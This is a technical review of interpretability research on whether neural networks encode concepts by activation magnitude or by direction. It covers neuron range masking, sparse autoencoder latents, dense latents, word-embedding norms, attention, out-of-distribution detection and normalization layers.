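Haider and colleagues tested Llama-3.2-3B and three smaller language models, BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2, on texts with class labels. These included news stories on four topics (AG-News), encyclopedia entries in 14 categories (DBPedia-14) and short texts expressing one of six emotions (Emotions). For each neuron, they calculated the mean μ and standard deviation σ of its values for each class, and used μ − 2.5σ to μ + 2.5σ as the range for that class. The values were roughly normally distributed, so this range should contain about 99% of them.

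For one Llama neuron, science and technology stories with activations near the class mean were about chips and processors. Stories near the top of the activation range also had a business side, such as subscription plans for Wi-Fi, and stories near the bottom leaned towards sport or world news. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a language model picked out the themes after it was given the class labels and each story's place in the range. One story it linked to sport was about genetically altered mice that could run like marathon racers.

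The causal check compared two ways of erasing a class. Whole-neuron masking sets the selected neurons to zero on every input, while range masking sets a neuron to zero only when its value falls in the target class's range. Haider and colleagues selected the top 50% of neurons in GPT-2 and the top 30% in Llama, ranked by average absolute value on the target class. The table shows the drop in accuracy under each method, in percentage points.

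| Model and data | Target class, range masking | Target class, whole neurons | Other classes, range masking | Other classes, whole neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, AG-News | 84.9 | 87.1 | 6.3 | 15.5 |
| GPT-2, DBPedia-14 | 78.2 | 81.0 | 1.5 | 15.4 |
| Llama, AG-News | 93.5 | 93.4 | 48.4 | 66.0 |
| Llama, Emotions | 79.7 | 79.5 | 59.4 | 69.6 |
| Llama, DBPedia-14 | 98.6 | 99.2 | 66.3 | 91.2 |

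Both methods did similar damage to the target class, but range masking did less to the other classes. It also did less harm to Llama's general text prediction. With AG-News topics as targets, perplexity rose from 7.0 to 8.0 under range masking and to 12.8 under whole-neuron masking. Range masking was still far from precise in Llama, where the other news topics lost about half their accuracy. It had almost no advantage on film reviews labelled only positive or negative. On one such data set, SST2, when one class was erased, the other lost 40 or 31 points under range masking and 42 or 33 under whole-neuron masking.

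### The same result without magnitude coding

Haider and colleagues conclude that concepts tend to occupy characteristic activation ranges within a neuron. This may describe the activation values accurately, but it doesn't show that the network uses the ranges, because the same results can occur in a network that gives every concept its own direction.

Suppose a network has two neurons and represents sport along (0.6, 0.8) and business along the perpendicular direction (0.8, −0.6). At strength 5, a sport text produces the activation (3, 4) and a business text produces (4, −3), so the first neuron is at 3 for sport and 4 for business. If its values vary around these means with a standard deviation of 0.1, the ranges are 2.75 to 3.25 for sport and 3.75 to 4.25 for business, with no overlap. But a linear probe in later layers can detect each topic along its own direction, so no part of the network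 needs to separate a 3 from a 4 on the first neuron.

Masking the first neuron in this network reproduces the published pattern:

| | Sport probe on a sport text | Business probe on a business text |
|---|---|---|
| No masking | 5 | 5 |
| Range masking, target sport | 3.2 | 5 |
| Whole-neuron masking | 3.2 | 1.8 |

With both thresholds at 4, either method erases sport, but only whole-neuron masking erases business as well.

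Both methods are almost certain to damage the target equally, because nearly all the target's values fall inside its range, where the methods do the same thing. On other texts, range masking changes only some of the selected neurons, so it usually does less harm. Haider and colleagues varied the width of the range in GPT-2 on AG-News, and the results fit this explanation. Widening it from 0.3 to 2.4 standard deviations on each side of the mean lowered accuracy on the target from 90% to 61%, but accuracy on the other topics only from 94.5% to 93.1%. At 4.5 standard deviations, accuracy was 60% on the target and 88% on the other topics, because the extra width took in few target values but many from other topics.

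Changing fewer values can sometimes do more damage, since it can leave a vector with an unusual combination of entries. When GPT-2 classified texts from the other news topics, the probability it gave to the correct topic fell by 22 percentage points under range masking, which changes fewer values, and by 16 under whole-neuron masking.

The ranges also overlap more than the paper's abstract suggests in calling the overlap minimal. An appendix compares pairs of classes by how well a neuron's value separates them. In Llama, the overlap was more than half in 56% of the comparisons on AG-News and 76% on Emotions. Only BERT on DBPedia-14 came close to the abstract's description, with an overlap below a quarter in 86% of comparisons. Haider and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that the distributions partly overlap and that their method can't fully separate the concepts.

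A range of 2.5 standard deviations on each side of a class's mean includes much of a neighbouring class unless the two means are far apart. If two classes have the same standard deviation and their means are one standard deviation apart, 93% of the second class's values fall in the first class's range. The share falls to 69% at two standard deviations, 31% at three, and 7% at four. This overlap probably explains much of the damage to other classes in Llama.

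The method for choosing neurons also inflates the number that seem to respond to several concepts. Haider and colleagues count a neuron as polysemantic (encoding several concepts) if it is among the 30% with the largest average absolute values for more than one class. In GPT-2, more than 60% of the top neurons for positive film reviews were also top neurons for negative ones. But a neuron with a large, nearly constant value, such as 50, on every text would qualify for both classes without responding to either.

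### Controls that could separate the explanations

Haider and colleagues don't report a control that repeats the experiment along random directions. This would involve randomly rotating the whole coordinate system, calculating each class's range along the new axes, and masking values within those ranges. If this spared the other classes equally well, the original result would reflect the distance between classes in activation space rather than anything about neurons.

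Geometry gives a reason to expect random axes to do well. For any set of perpendicular axes, the squared gaps between two class means add up to the squared distance between the means. In the example, the means are (3, 4) and (4, −3), so the gaps along the two neurons are 1 and 7, and their squares average 25. The gaps along the sport and business directions are both 5, which gives the same average. The total variance within each class is also the same for any set of perpendicular axes. Neurons therefore can't separate classes better than random perpendicular axes on average, although they can concentrate the separation along fewer axes. Normal distributions are also unsurprising, because a neuron's value is a sum of many contributions, and such sums tend towards a normal distribution whatever they represent.

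Even if neurons did better than random axes, the reason might only be that some concepts align with neurons. A more decisive test would move a neuron from one class's range to another's without changing any other entry. In the example, raising the first neuron from 3 to 4 on a sport text gives (4, 4). The sport probe then returns 5.6 and the business probe 0.8, so the network still identifies the text as sport. If the network identified topics by the neuron's magnitude, the same change would make it identify the text as business. Masking can't distinguish the two cases, because zero may lie outside both ranges.

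Another experiment in the paper suggests that at least some topics have their own directions. At layer 14 of Llama, Haider and colleagues took the average activation for one news topic, subtracted the average for the others, and moved activations along the resulting vector, away from the topic. For one topic, this lowered accuracy by 98 points on the target topic and 1 point on the others, compared with 98 and 34 points for range masking. The contrast was similar for a second topic but not for a third, and the fourth topic's vector barely affected accuracy on that topic. When they recalculated the vectors from the last token only, accuracy fell by 94 points on the fourth topic and 3 points on the others.

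However, removing an activation's entire component along such a vector destroyed accuracy on every topic and raised perplexity by more than 900, so these directions encoded more than the topic.

Haider and colleagues also applied range masking to the latents of two SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. They selected 81 latents from a dictionary of about 16,000 and 59 from one of about 65,000. With the larger dictionary, masking whole latents lowered accuracy on other DBPedia-14 categories by 17.5 points and raised perplexity by 6.2, compared with 9.8 points and 0.3 for range masking. The two methods had almost the same effect on the target's predicted probability.

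They take this as a sign that the latents still mix related concepts. But a latent with one meaning could give the same result. For example, a latent for proper names might typically activate at strength 5 in entries about companies and at strength 2 in entries about plants. Masking it only near strength 5 would leave the plant entries largely unaffected, even though the latent represents names in both. The selection also favoured widely shared latents, since a latent had to be active on at least 10% of a category's training texts.

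### Sorting a latent's activations by strength

Researchers have checked latents at different activation levels since the first large SAE study, by Bricken and colleagues, who were concerned that many neurons seem to have one meaning if you look only at their strongest examples. They therefore divided each latent's activations into 11 equal intervals between zero and its maximum, and sampled from all of them. An annotator who didn't know whether he was looking at a neuron or a latent scored 412 intervals from 162 neurons and latents. He based each score on his confidence in an explanation and how well it fitted the activations and their effect on the output. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, and a score above 8 meant quite interpretable.

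Higher activation intervals fitted the explanations better than lower ones. But the annotator judged every interval against a single explanation for the whole latent, so a low interval with a clear but different meaning would count as inconsistent, just as random noise would. The procedure can show where an explanation stops fitting, but not which explanation would fit better there.

Bricken and colleagues suggest that a latent might lie at a slight angle to the feature it ought to represent. Suppose the latent tilts 15 degrees towards a second feature that is perpendicular to the first. At strength 5, the first feature activates the latent at 4.8 and the second activates it at 1.3. The weak activations would then include every strong example of the second feature. A researcher would find one coherent property at low strength and another at high strength, which is the pattern expected from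 magnitude coding. But the two features would still have separate directions, and rotating the latent by 15 degrees to align with the first would completely remove its response to the second. It is therefore important to look at the rest of the activation vector, where the second feature's texts have a component of 4.8 perpendicular to the latent that later layers could use to identify them.

Weak activations can have at least four explanations, and each one predicts something different.

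| Explanation | What weakly activating texts share | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Nothing, or only strong features on overlapping directions | Removing those other features should remove the weak activation |
| Weak evidence | Hints of the latent's property, which some of the texts have | Clearer context should raise or eliminate the activation |
| A broader version of the concept | A wider category that also includes the strong examples | A small artificial increase should favour the whole category |
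| A second meaning | A property that the strong examples lack | A small increase should favour that property, and a larger one should replace it |

The labels can also be wrong. Bricken and colleagues studied a latent for DNA sequences by comparing it with a rule that matched strings of the letters A, T, C and G. All ten random examples above activation strength 6 were DNA, but many of the weaker ones didn't match the rule. In a sample across several strengths, nearly all the cases where the latent and the rule disagreed were DNA in a form the rule missed, such as triplets separated by spaces. The latent also activated on a prefix that normally precedes DNA. Setting the latent to zero made the model worse at predicting the sequence that followed, so this activation was useful evidence and not an error.

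A Hebrew latent is harder to interpret. Most of its strong activations were on Hebrew, but it also activated weakly on other languages, especially those with non-Latin scripts. It might represent unfamiliar scripts in general at low strength and Hebrew at high strength. This would be a broader version of the concept rather than a second meaning, because Hebrew is itself one of those scripts. The weak activations could also be interference. Bricken and colleagues note that different languages rarely occur together, so a network can easily store them on overlapping directions. To decide between these explanations, researchers would need to know whether later layers use the weak activations to predict scripts other than Hebrew.

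The Arabic latent from the same study has a counterpart in a second model with the same design and training data but different random starting weights. The two latents' activations had a correlation of 0.91, but the counterpart was more specific to Arabic at activation strengths between 0 and 1. If the first latent's unexplained weak activations had a meaning that the training data strongly favoured, they would probably appear in the second model too. The difference therefore suggests that the weak activations come from noise or a slightly wrong direction, but this is only one pair of latents.

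The neuron that best matched the Arabic latent responded to many languages other than English. Magnitude coding would suit these languages because they are mutually exclusive. The plot of the neuron's activations distinguishes only Arabic, which forms a thin sliver, so it doesn't show whether each language has its own range. But the model had little need for separate ranges in that neuron, because the Arabic latent's direction has coefficients with absolute values of at least 0.1 on 27 neurons, and later layers could identify Arabic from the combination.

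Researchers have tested latents more thoroughly than neuron ranges in one respect. Bricken and colleagues randomly shuffled the entries within each of the model's weight matrices, which keeps the individual weights but destroys what the model learned, and trained another SAE on the shuffled model. Many of the new latents responded to single tokens, and the researchers couldn't find sensible explanations for the rest. This is good evidence that the original latents reflect something learned, but the test compared latents as a whole, not their weak activations.

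### From simple rules to relevance ratings

Character-based rules work for Arabic and DNA but not for most concepts. The later *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) described a much larger model's latents for concepts such as brain sciences. In a follow-up, Anthropic asked versions of its Claude model to rate, from 0 to 10, how relevant a latent's concept was to texts that activated the latent. Most of the texts contained the concept, but its relevance varied.

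The follow-up distinguishes a latent's specificity (how likely the concept is to be present when the latent is active) from its sensitivity (how likely the latent is to activate when the concept is present). Researchers can measure specificity separately at each activation strength, as Bricken and colleagues did for the Arabic latent. A second meaning would lower specificity in its range, but so would noise, weak evidence or a broader concept. Relevance ratings have the same weakness, because a reader can't tell from a score of 1 for brain sciences what else the text is about.

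Some newer measures use activation strength even less. In *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence*, Filus and Pokuciński (2026) propose a score for SAEs trained on image models. They count a latent as active only when it exceeds its mean activation in training. For pairs of images that activate the latent, they calculate the fraction of latents active in either image that are active in both. If one image activates latents 1, 2 and 3 and another activates 2, 3 and 4, they share two of four latents, which gives 0.5.

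This score is useful for finding latents with mixed meanings, but not for finding meanings that depend on magnitude. Suppose half of a latent's images show one thing at moderate strength and half show another at high strength. If pairs score 0.5 within each group and 0 between groups, the average would be about 0.25. A latent with one loosely defined meaning could get the same score. Filus and Pokuciński show a latent whose nine strongest images mix islands and musical instruments. Both meanings occur at the top of the range, so magnitude does not separate them.

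### Latents that are active much of the time

For some latents, being active reveals very little. Let p be the share of all tokens on which a latent is active. By Bayes' rule,

P(property | active) = P(active | property) × P(property) / p

The first factor on the right can't exceed 1, so finding the latent active can multiply the probability of any property by at most 1/p. The Arabic latent was active on less than 0.2% of tokens, and finding it active raised the probability of Arabic more than 600-fold, to 81%. For a latent active on half of all tokens, the limit is 2, so if it carries much information, most of that information has to be in how strongly it activates.

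Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, examined dense latents in Gemma 2 2B, defined as those active on more than 10% of tokens. To test whether SAE training had created them by accident, they removed the directions of the dense latents from the model's activations at layer 25 and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE learned far fewer dense latents, which did not happen when they instead removed the directions of the same number of ordinary latents. Dense latents therefore seem to represent something already present in the activations on most tokens.

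Many latents that are active on a large share of tokens form antipodal pairs. Sun and colleagues measured this by multiplying the cosine similarity of two latents' encoder directions by that of their decoder directions. The product is close to 1 when the two encoder directions are nearly opposite and the two decoder directions are too. Most latents that were active on more than 30% of tokens had a partner with a score above 0.9. The activation strengths of two paired latents are easiest to interpret together, as a single signed position along one direction.

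Sun and colleagues found some dense latents for which an activation's position along the latent's direction tracked the distance from the start of a sentence, a paragraph or the whole text. Their criterion was an absolute rank correlation above 0.4. They used this position rather than the latent's strength because the information might continue below the SAE's threshold. A larger value means further into the text, so this is a matter of degree rather than magnitude coding.

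Dense latents in the middle layers are closer to having several meanings. The active member of a pair often changed when the topic did, but the topics differed from text to text. In one text, one member of a layer 12 pair seemed to be active for facts about a casino and the other for the search for a buyer. In another text, the same pair seemed to separate healthcare from a press conference.

Sun and colleagues tested such pairs by steering the model towards one latent or the other and asking a judge model which latent's examples the continuation resembled. For the 11 pairs with the best results, the judge found 2% to 5% of cases unclear when the examples came from the same text, and 53% to 80% when they came from other texts. They suggest that these directions work like registers that store whichever idea is currently active, although they can't rule out that the directions represent a general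 property that people find hard to name. In either case, the meaning changed with the context, not the activation strength. Sorting activations from many texts by strength would mix these meanings, and a researcher could mistake the mixture for noise.

Other dense latents affect the output more directly. One that promotes tokens beginning with R was active on 16% of tokens. Words beginning with R are much rarer than that in English, so its activation is weak evidence that the next word begins with R.

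Another group lies mostly in directions that have almost no direct effect on the scores for the next token. The combined activation of one pair in this group correlated strongly with the entropy of the model's prediction, which measures how evenly the model spreads probability over possible tokens. Removing one of these directions changed the entropy, but much less when Sun and colleagues froze the scaling in RMSNorm, the layer that brings each vector to a standard size. Activation strength along this direction therefore seems to affect the model's confidence mainly by changing the length of the whole vector.

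## Vector length as a sign of word frequency, informativeness and confidence

The norm, or length, of a whole activation vector can matter in a model even though it isn't the magnitude of any particular feature, as seems to be the case with the entropy-related direction in Gemma 2 2B. The norm is easy to measure, and researchers have studied it for more than a decade, starting with the vectors of single words.

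### Why training gives words different lengths

A word embedding is a vector that represents a word in the same way in every text. Word2vec, a small network from 2013, learns these vectors by predicting which words occur near each other. The vectors start close to zero, and each occurrence of a word moves its vector slightly in a direction that improves the prediction of its neighbours. Rare words therefore tend to have short vectors.

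For more frequent words, the length also depends on whether the updates point in the same direction. Ten updates of 0.1 in the same direction produce a vector of length 1. If five point along (1, 0) and five along (0, 1), the result is (0.5, 0.5), with a length of 0.71. Equal updates in opposite directions cancel. A word that always occurs in the same kind of context should therefore have a longer vector than an equally frequent word with varied contexts.

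Schakel and Wilson (2015), in *Measuring Word Significance using Distributed Representations of Words*, trained word2vec on the titles and abstracts of about 29,000 physics papers. Most names of months appeared only in the dates of schools and conferences, so they are a convenient set of words with nearly the same contexts. The exception was "may", which was usually a verb in the lowercased text.

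| Word | Occurrences | Vector length |
|---|---|---|
| october | 11 | 3.83 |
| august | 31 | 5.10 |
| june | 73 | 5.95 |
| may | 2,229 | 2.23 |
| the | 257,866 | 1.49 |

Across the whole vocabulary, average vector length rose with frequency up to about 30 occurrences and then fell. Schakel and Wilson proposed using length together with frequency to measure a word's significance. Proper nouns and function words such as "of" separated clearly once they were frequent enough. But verbs, which carry a good deal of meaning, overlapped with function words among the short vectors. Length therefore seems to measure how distinctive a word's contexts are rather than how much the word matters.

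Twelve month names are too few to separate the effects of frequency and context very well. *Controlled Experiments for Word Embeddings* (2015) separated them by deriving "pseudowords" from real words, halving the frequency at each step but keeping the same distribution of neighbouring words. The pseudowords' vector lengths still changed with frequency, so frequency has an effect of its own. However, the words kept roughly the same order of length at each frequency, which frequency can't explain.

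### Squared length and information gain

Oyama, Yokoi and Shimodaira (2022), in *Norm of Word Embedding Encodes Information Gain*, worked out what the remaining differences measure. They define a word's information gain as the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the distribution of words near it and the distribution of words in the whole corpus:

KL(w) = Σ p(w′|w) log [p(w′|w) / p(w′)]

The sum runs over every possible neighbour w′. It is zero if knowing that w is nearby doesn't change the probability of any other word. In the corpus, it was 0.04 for "the" and above 10 for the rarest and most specialized words.

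The derivation starts from the model that word2vec fits. If training is perfect, the probability of neighbour w′ is proportional to q(w′) exp(u·v), where u is the vector of w, v is a second vector that the network learns for w′ as a neighbour, and q is a fixed distribution over words. Suppose some vector u₀ gives the word frequencies of the whole corpus. At u₀ the divergence is zero, which is its minimum, so its slope there is zero too. Near u₀ it therefore grows with the square of the distance:

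2 KL(w) ≈ (u − u₀)ᵀ G (u − u₀)

G is the covariance matrix of the neighbour vectors, weighted by word frequency. Training doesn't provide u₀, but Oyama and colleagues show that the average word vector is a good substitute. Multiplying the centred vectors by the square root of G makes the right-hand side an ordinary squared length.

In a one-dimensional example with two possible neighbours, whose vectors are 1 and −1 and which are equally common overall, u₀ = 0 and G = 1. A word at u = 0.2 has the first neighbour 60% of the time, and its divergence is 0.0196, close to the predicted 0.2²/2 = 0.02. At u = 0.4 the divergence is 0.074, almost four times as much. At u = −0.4 it is also 0.074, but the second neighbour is more likely. The sign of u determines which neighbour the word favours, and its distance from zero determines how strongly. The approximation fails far from u₀. At u = 2 it predicts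 a divergence of 2, but the true value is 0.60.

On a corpus of 17 million words, the squared length of the raw vectors was almost linearly related to information gain (R² = 0.83, among words with more than 1,000 occurrences). For two other measures, the entropy of a word's neighbours and the word's own improbability, R² was only about 0.4. On a larger corpus, the relation to information gain held after 100 passes through the text but not after 10, when rare words still had short vectors.

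Rare words also distort the measure. If a word occurs ten times and the researcher counts ten neighbours on each side, it has only 200 neighbours, which can't match the distribution of the whole corpus even if they are random. To estimate this bias, Oyama and colleagues shuffled the corpus ten times, recalculated each word's divergence and subtracted the average from the original value. Retraining the vectors on every shuffled corpus would have taken too long, so they corrected each word's squared length by subtracting the third percentile of the squared lengths of words with similar frequency.

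The correction made a large difference when they used length to tell which of two words was broader, as "cat" is broader than "munchkin", a breed of cat. They predicted that the broader word would have the shorter vector.

| Word pairs | Accuracy, raw squared length | Accuracy, corrected for frequency |
|---|---|---|
| Broader word is more frequent | 94% | 76% |
| Broader word is less frequent | 25% | 62% |

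Raw length mostly tracked frequency, which gave the right answer in the first group and the wrong one in the second. Corrected length was above chance in both. It also separated proper nouns from verbs better, raising the chance that a random proper noun outranked a random verb from 66% to 84%. Length therefore contains some information about context that frequency doesn't explain, though 62% is not much above chance.

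Oyama and colleagues extended the theory to language models, where the final vector predicts the next or missing token through a similar formula. The fit was much worse. Squared length explained 56% of the variance in information gain in RoBERTa but only 18% in BERT, 11% in Llama 2 and 5% in GPT-2. Transforming the vectors by G, as the theory requires, raised the share explained to 43% for GPT-2 and 13% for Llama 2 but lowered it for the other two. They conclude that an approximate linear relation seems to hold, but these results support that only weakly. One likely reason for the poor fit is that language models often make confident predictions that are far from the overall word frequencies, and the approximation fails there.

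### How length affects attention

A correlation between vector length and a property such as word frequency doesn't show that a network uses length. Length does have a direct effect in attention, the mechanism by which transformers move information between tokens. For each token, an attention head transforms the vectors of the available tokens, multiplies each result by an attention weight and adds them up. A weight of 0.8 on a transformed vector of length 0.5 contributes a vector of length 0.4, while a weight of 0.2 on one of length 4 contributes a vector of length 0.8.

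In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) measured attention weights and the lengths of the transformed vectors they multiply in BERT, an early transformer, on 992 Wikipedia passages. Earlier researchers had found that BERT gives very large attention weights to the separator token that marks the end of a passage. Kobayashi and colleagues found that this token's transformed vectors were short where its weights were large (a rank correlation of −0.69), so the token contributed little. For ordinary words, weight and length were almost unrelated.

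In BERT, rarer words had longer transformed vectors, with a rank correlation of 0.75, or 0.69 without special tokens, full stops and commas. Attention weights were less strongly correlated with word frequency, at 0.06 and 0.28 respectively. BERT therefore seems to limit the influence of common words mainly through shorter vectors. In a German–English translation model, including vector length also made it easier to identify which words corresponded, reducing the error rate in the best layer from 29.8% to 25.0%. Two dedicated alignment programs had error rates of 28.4% and 21.0%.

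The length of a token's vector after the head's transformation determines how much the token contributes to the sum. The transformation stretches some directions and shrinks others, so a token can have a small effect on its neighbours even if its original vector was not short. BERT normalizes the vectors that enter each head, so the differences that Kobayashi and colleagues measured probably come mostly from the direction of the original vector.

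### Token vectors in current models

For today's language models, these results are only of historical interest, and the relation between length and frequency varies from model to model. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, used this relation to estimate how often certain tokens appeared in the training data of four recent models. They counted tokens in 540 MB of public text, weighted the counts by an assumed mix of training data, and compared them with the lengths of the models' input vectors.

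Vector length was a reliable sign that a token had never occurred in training. Some vocabularies contain empty slots that are not used in training, and in Qwen3.8-27B these had a typical length of 0.23, against 0.93 for ordinary tokens. In all four models, 13 of the 256 single-byte tokens had far shorter vectors than the trained ones, and those 13 represent the byte values that can't occur in valid text.

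Among trained tokens, length was a poorer guide to frequency. In Qwen3.8-27B, the typical length rose from 0.78 for the rarest tokens to 1.11 for those that occur about once in every 5,600 tokens, then fell to 1.05 for the most frequent. Qwen3.5-9B has the same vocabulary, but its lengths peaked at 0.96 for tokens about thirty times rarer than those at Qwen3.8-27B's peak, and fell to 0.79 among very frequent ones. In MiniMax-M3.1-Flash, length rose with frequency throughout. When length rises and then falls, the same length can correspond to two frequencies. Zhang and colleagues' length-based frequency estimates for the bytes of rare characters were too low by a factor of more than 50 in two of the models.

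The relationship between vector length and frequency also depends on which matrix is measured. A language model has an input vector for reading each token and, unless the two are tied, a separate output vector for predicting it. In Qwen3.8-27B, the lengths of the output vectors had almost no correlation with frequency. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (2026) reports the opposite pattern in OLMo-1B early in training. Its separate input vectors had barely changed from their starting lengths, while its output vectors grew with frequency up to about 10,000 occurrences and then shrank.

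Other studies report that rarer tokens have longer vectors throughout. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) finds larger output norms for tokens that a model is less likely to generate, and *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) cites earlier work with the same result for embeddings. Both patterns can be correct, since vector lengths depend on how long the model trained, how strongly training shrinks its weights, and how the updates for common tokens combine. So a researcher can't assume a longer vector means a rarer or more informative token without calibrating the relation for that model.

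The same problem affects the vectors inside the network, which change with context. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses an activation's norm, divided by the median norm, as one of several signals to pick out tokens worth examining. The relevant tokens sometimes had high values and sometimes low ones, so the method has to choose which to look for separately for each data set and model.

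### Length as confidence

The link between length and confidence has a simpler derivation. A classifier, or the last step of a language model, computes a score (a logit) for each class as the dot product of the final vector h with that class's weight vector. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the temperature, which is normally 1. Lowering it concentrates the probability on the class with the highest logit. Multiplying h by a positive number c multiplies every dot product by c, so each zᵢ/T becomes czᵢ/T, which equals zᵢ/(T/c). Making the final vector c times as long therefore has the same effect as dividing the temperature by c.

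Suppose the weight vectors are (1, 0) for cat, (0, 1) for dog and (1, −2) for car. With h = (2, 1), the logits are 2, 1 and 0.

| c | Logits | Cat | Dog | Car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0 | 50.6% | 30.7% | 18.6% |
| 1 | 2, 1, 0 | 66.5% | 24.5% | 9.0% |
| 2 | 4, 2, 0 | 86.7% | 11.7% | 1.6% |

If the classifier has no biases, the direction of h alone determines which class scores highest, because changing the length of h doesn't change the order of the classes. With biases, the highest-scoring class can change as h gets longer, as in the *Codebook Features* example. In earlier layers, length can also affect identity through any later threshold.

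Training links length to confidence because the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability. Doubling the vector lowers the loss from 0.41 to 0.14 if the picture shows a cat, but raises it from 1.41 to 2.14 if it shows a dog. Gradient descent therefore tends to lengthen the vectors of inputs that the network classifies correctly and shorten those of inputs it misclassifies.

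In most language models, though, the length of the final activation can't directly act as a temperature, because a last normalization step removes it before the model computes logits, as *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (2026) describes. A component can still change the model's confidence by adding length in directions that hardly affect the logits, because the normalization then shrinks the rest of the activation.

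### Unfamiliar images

Image classifiers that compute their logits directly from the final vector offer a better test. If training lengthens the vectors of familiar images, unfamiliar images should have shorter ones. *Block Selection Method for Using Feature Norm in Out-of-distribution Detection* (2022) cites several earlier findings that they do, and others that the norm reflects image quality in face recognition. Its own detector uses the norm from an earlier stage of the network. Because not every stage separates ordinary training images from distorted versions of them, it selects the stage where their norms differ most.

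The same paper notes that people can construct meaningless or subtly altered images that activate a network strongly. A long vector therefore shows that the network's filters responded, not that the image contains anything the network has learned to recognize. *Out-of-distribution detection based on subspace projection of high-dimensional features* (2024) adds that a single measure such as the norm works poorly with very many classes, and combines the norm with three measures of angle.

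In other detectors, a long vector makes an image look *less* familiar. *Feature Density Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Normalizing Flows* (2024) estimates how typical an image's vector is of the training data. A perfect picture of a cat could be judged unfamiliar because its vector is unusually long. Scaling all vectors to length 1 made the detector much better at recognizing images very different from the training data. *Mahalanobis++* (2025) found a similar problem in detectors that measure distance from the training data, which mistook unfamiliar images with short vectors for familiar ones. Halving the length of the unfamiliar images' vectors made the detector accept all of them as familiar.

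These results conflict less than they seem to, because the detectors measure from different points. The norm is the distance from zero, but uninformative inputs may not end up there. Huang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Space Singularity for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, observed that the vectors of unfamiliar images gather around one point, and they treated an image as familiar if its vector was far enough from that point. Oyama and colleagues likewise had to measure a word's distance from the vector that represents no particular context. In both cases, distance from a neutral point was in principle a better measure than the raw norm.

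### A degree alongside an identity

In nearly all of this evidence, direction determines which word, context or class a vector represents, and length is related to a quantity, such as word frequency, how much a word changes the expected context, or how certain a classification is. This makes length closer to intensity coding than to magnitude coding. The vectors for "june" and "october" differ in length because one month occurred more often in the corpus, and nothing suggests that lengthening the "october" vector would make it represent "june" in word2vec.

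Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, compared the information carried by direction and length in seven language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They trained linear probes to detect truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity from the full activation vector, from the same vector scaled to length 1, and from its original length alone. Probes trained on the scaled vectors performed about as well as those trained on the full vectors, while probes trained on length alone performed close to chance.

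This is good evidence that the models can represent these properties without using the norm. It is weaker evidence that the norm has no second meaning, since a linear probe would miss a property that appears only in a middle range of lengths. A probe with several thresholds would be a fairer test and easy to run.

Aparin and Gaintseva also changed the length directly, by rotating activations to a fixed angle with a concept's direction and then multiplying their norms by 0.9 to 1.2. This had little effect on how strongly the output showed the concept. After large rotations, however, increasing the length reduced perplexity on ordinary text by a factor of up to 1.8. Length therefore affected the models' predictions but did not act as a label for a different concept, at least over that narrow range.

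The evidence that vector length reflects informativeness is weaker than the evidence that length is separate from word identity. Frequency is the most serious confound, and Oyama and colleagues' correction shows that it accounts for much of the raw effect but not all of it. A network also may not use length to represent frequency. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) found that rarer tokens had embeddings with more variance, and so generally longer ones, but that the first normalization layer evened out the lengths. Information about frequency remained after normalization, and one attention head's built-in preference for each token had a rank correlation of −0.68 with the token's frequency. The later layers must have been getting this information from the vectors' direction.

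Layer and position can also produce false patterns. Norms grow with depth in many models, so comparing words across layers would mix the effect of the word with that of the layer. Aparin and Gaintseva found that norms varied much more in Gemma than in Llama or Qwen models, and varied least after the last block, so a result from one layer or model may not hold in another. The first token of a text often has an exceptionally long vector. If many texts in a sample begin with "The", that word will have a large average norm whatever it contributes to the meaning, and dividing every norm by the overall median won't remove the effect. To avoid these problems, researchers would have to compare the same token at the same layer and position, in contexts where it is more and less informative.

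## What normalization layers and very large activations leave of magnitude

A transformer can give the first token of a text an exceptionally long vector without overwhelming the next layer, because a normalization step rescales every vector before a layer processes it. A layer therefore can't use a vector's overall length to distinguish two properties. Magnitude coding is still possible because normalization preserves how large or small a feature's strength is compared with the rest of the same vector.

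### What the formulas remove

Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, write the RMSNorm of Llama models as

nⱼ = wⱼxⱼ / √(mean(x²) + ε)

The learned weights wⱼ are the same for every input, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the weights are all 1 and we ignore ε, the vector (3, 4) has a mean square of 12.5, whose square root is 3.54, so the output is (0.85, 1.13). Doubling both components to (6, 8) gives the same output, while doubling only the first to (6, 4) gives (1.18, 0.78).

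GPT-2 and other older models use LayerNorm, which Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, give as

LN(x) = γ (x − mean(x)) / √(Var(x) + ε) + β

Here γ and β are learned parameters that scale and shift each entry separately. LayerNorm subtracts the average entry before it divides, so adding the same number to every entry doesn't change the output either. For example, (1, 2, 6) and (11, 12, 16) give the same output. A layer after a LayerNorm therefore can't read any information from the direction in which all entries are equal.

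### Strength relative to a reference

Suppose a token's vector consists only of a component of strength a along a direction u. Normalization returns the same vector for a = 1 and a = 2, so the next layer can't distinguish the two levels. The result changes if the vector also has a fixed component at right angles to u. The table gives the position along u after rescaling each vector to length 1. (RMSNorm uses a different standard length, which multiplies all these values by the same constant.)

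| Length of the fixed component | Position at a = 1 | Position at a = 2 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.707 | 0.894 | 1.26 |
| 10 | 0.0995 | 0.196 | 1.97 |
| 100 | 0.0100 | 0.0200 | 1.9997 |

With a fixed component of length 100, the ratio is within 0.02% of 2, so the two levels remain almost perfectly distinct.

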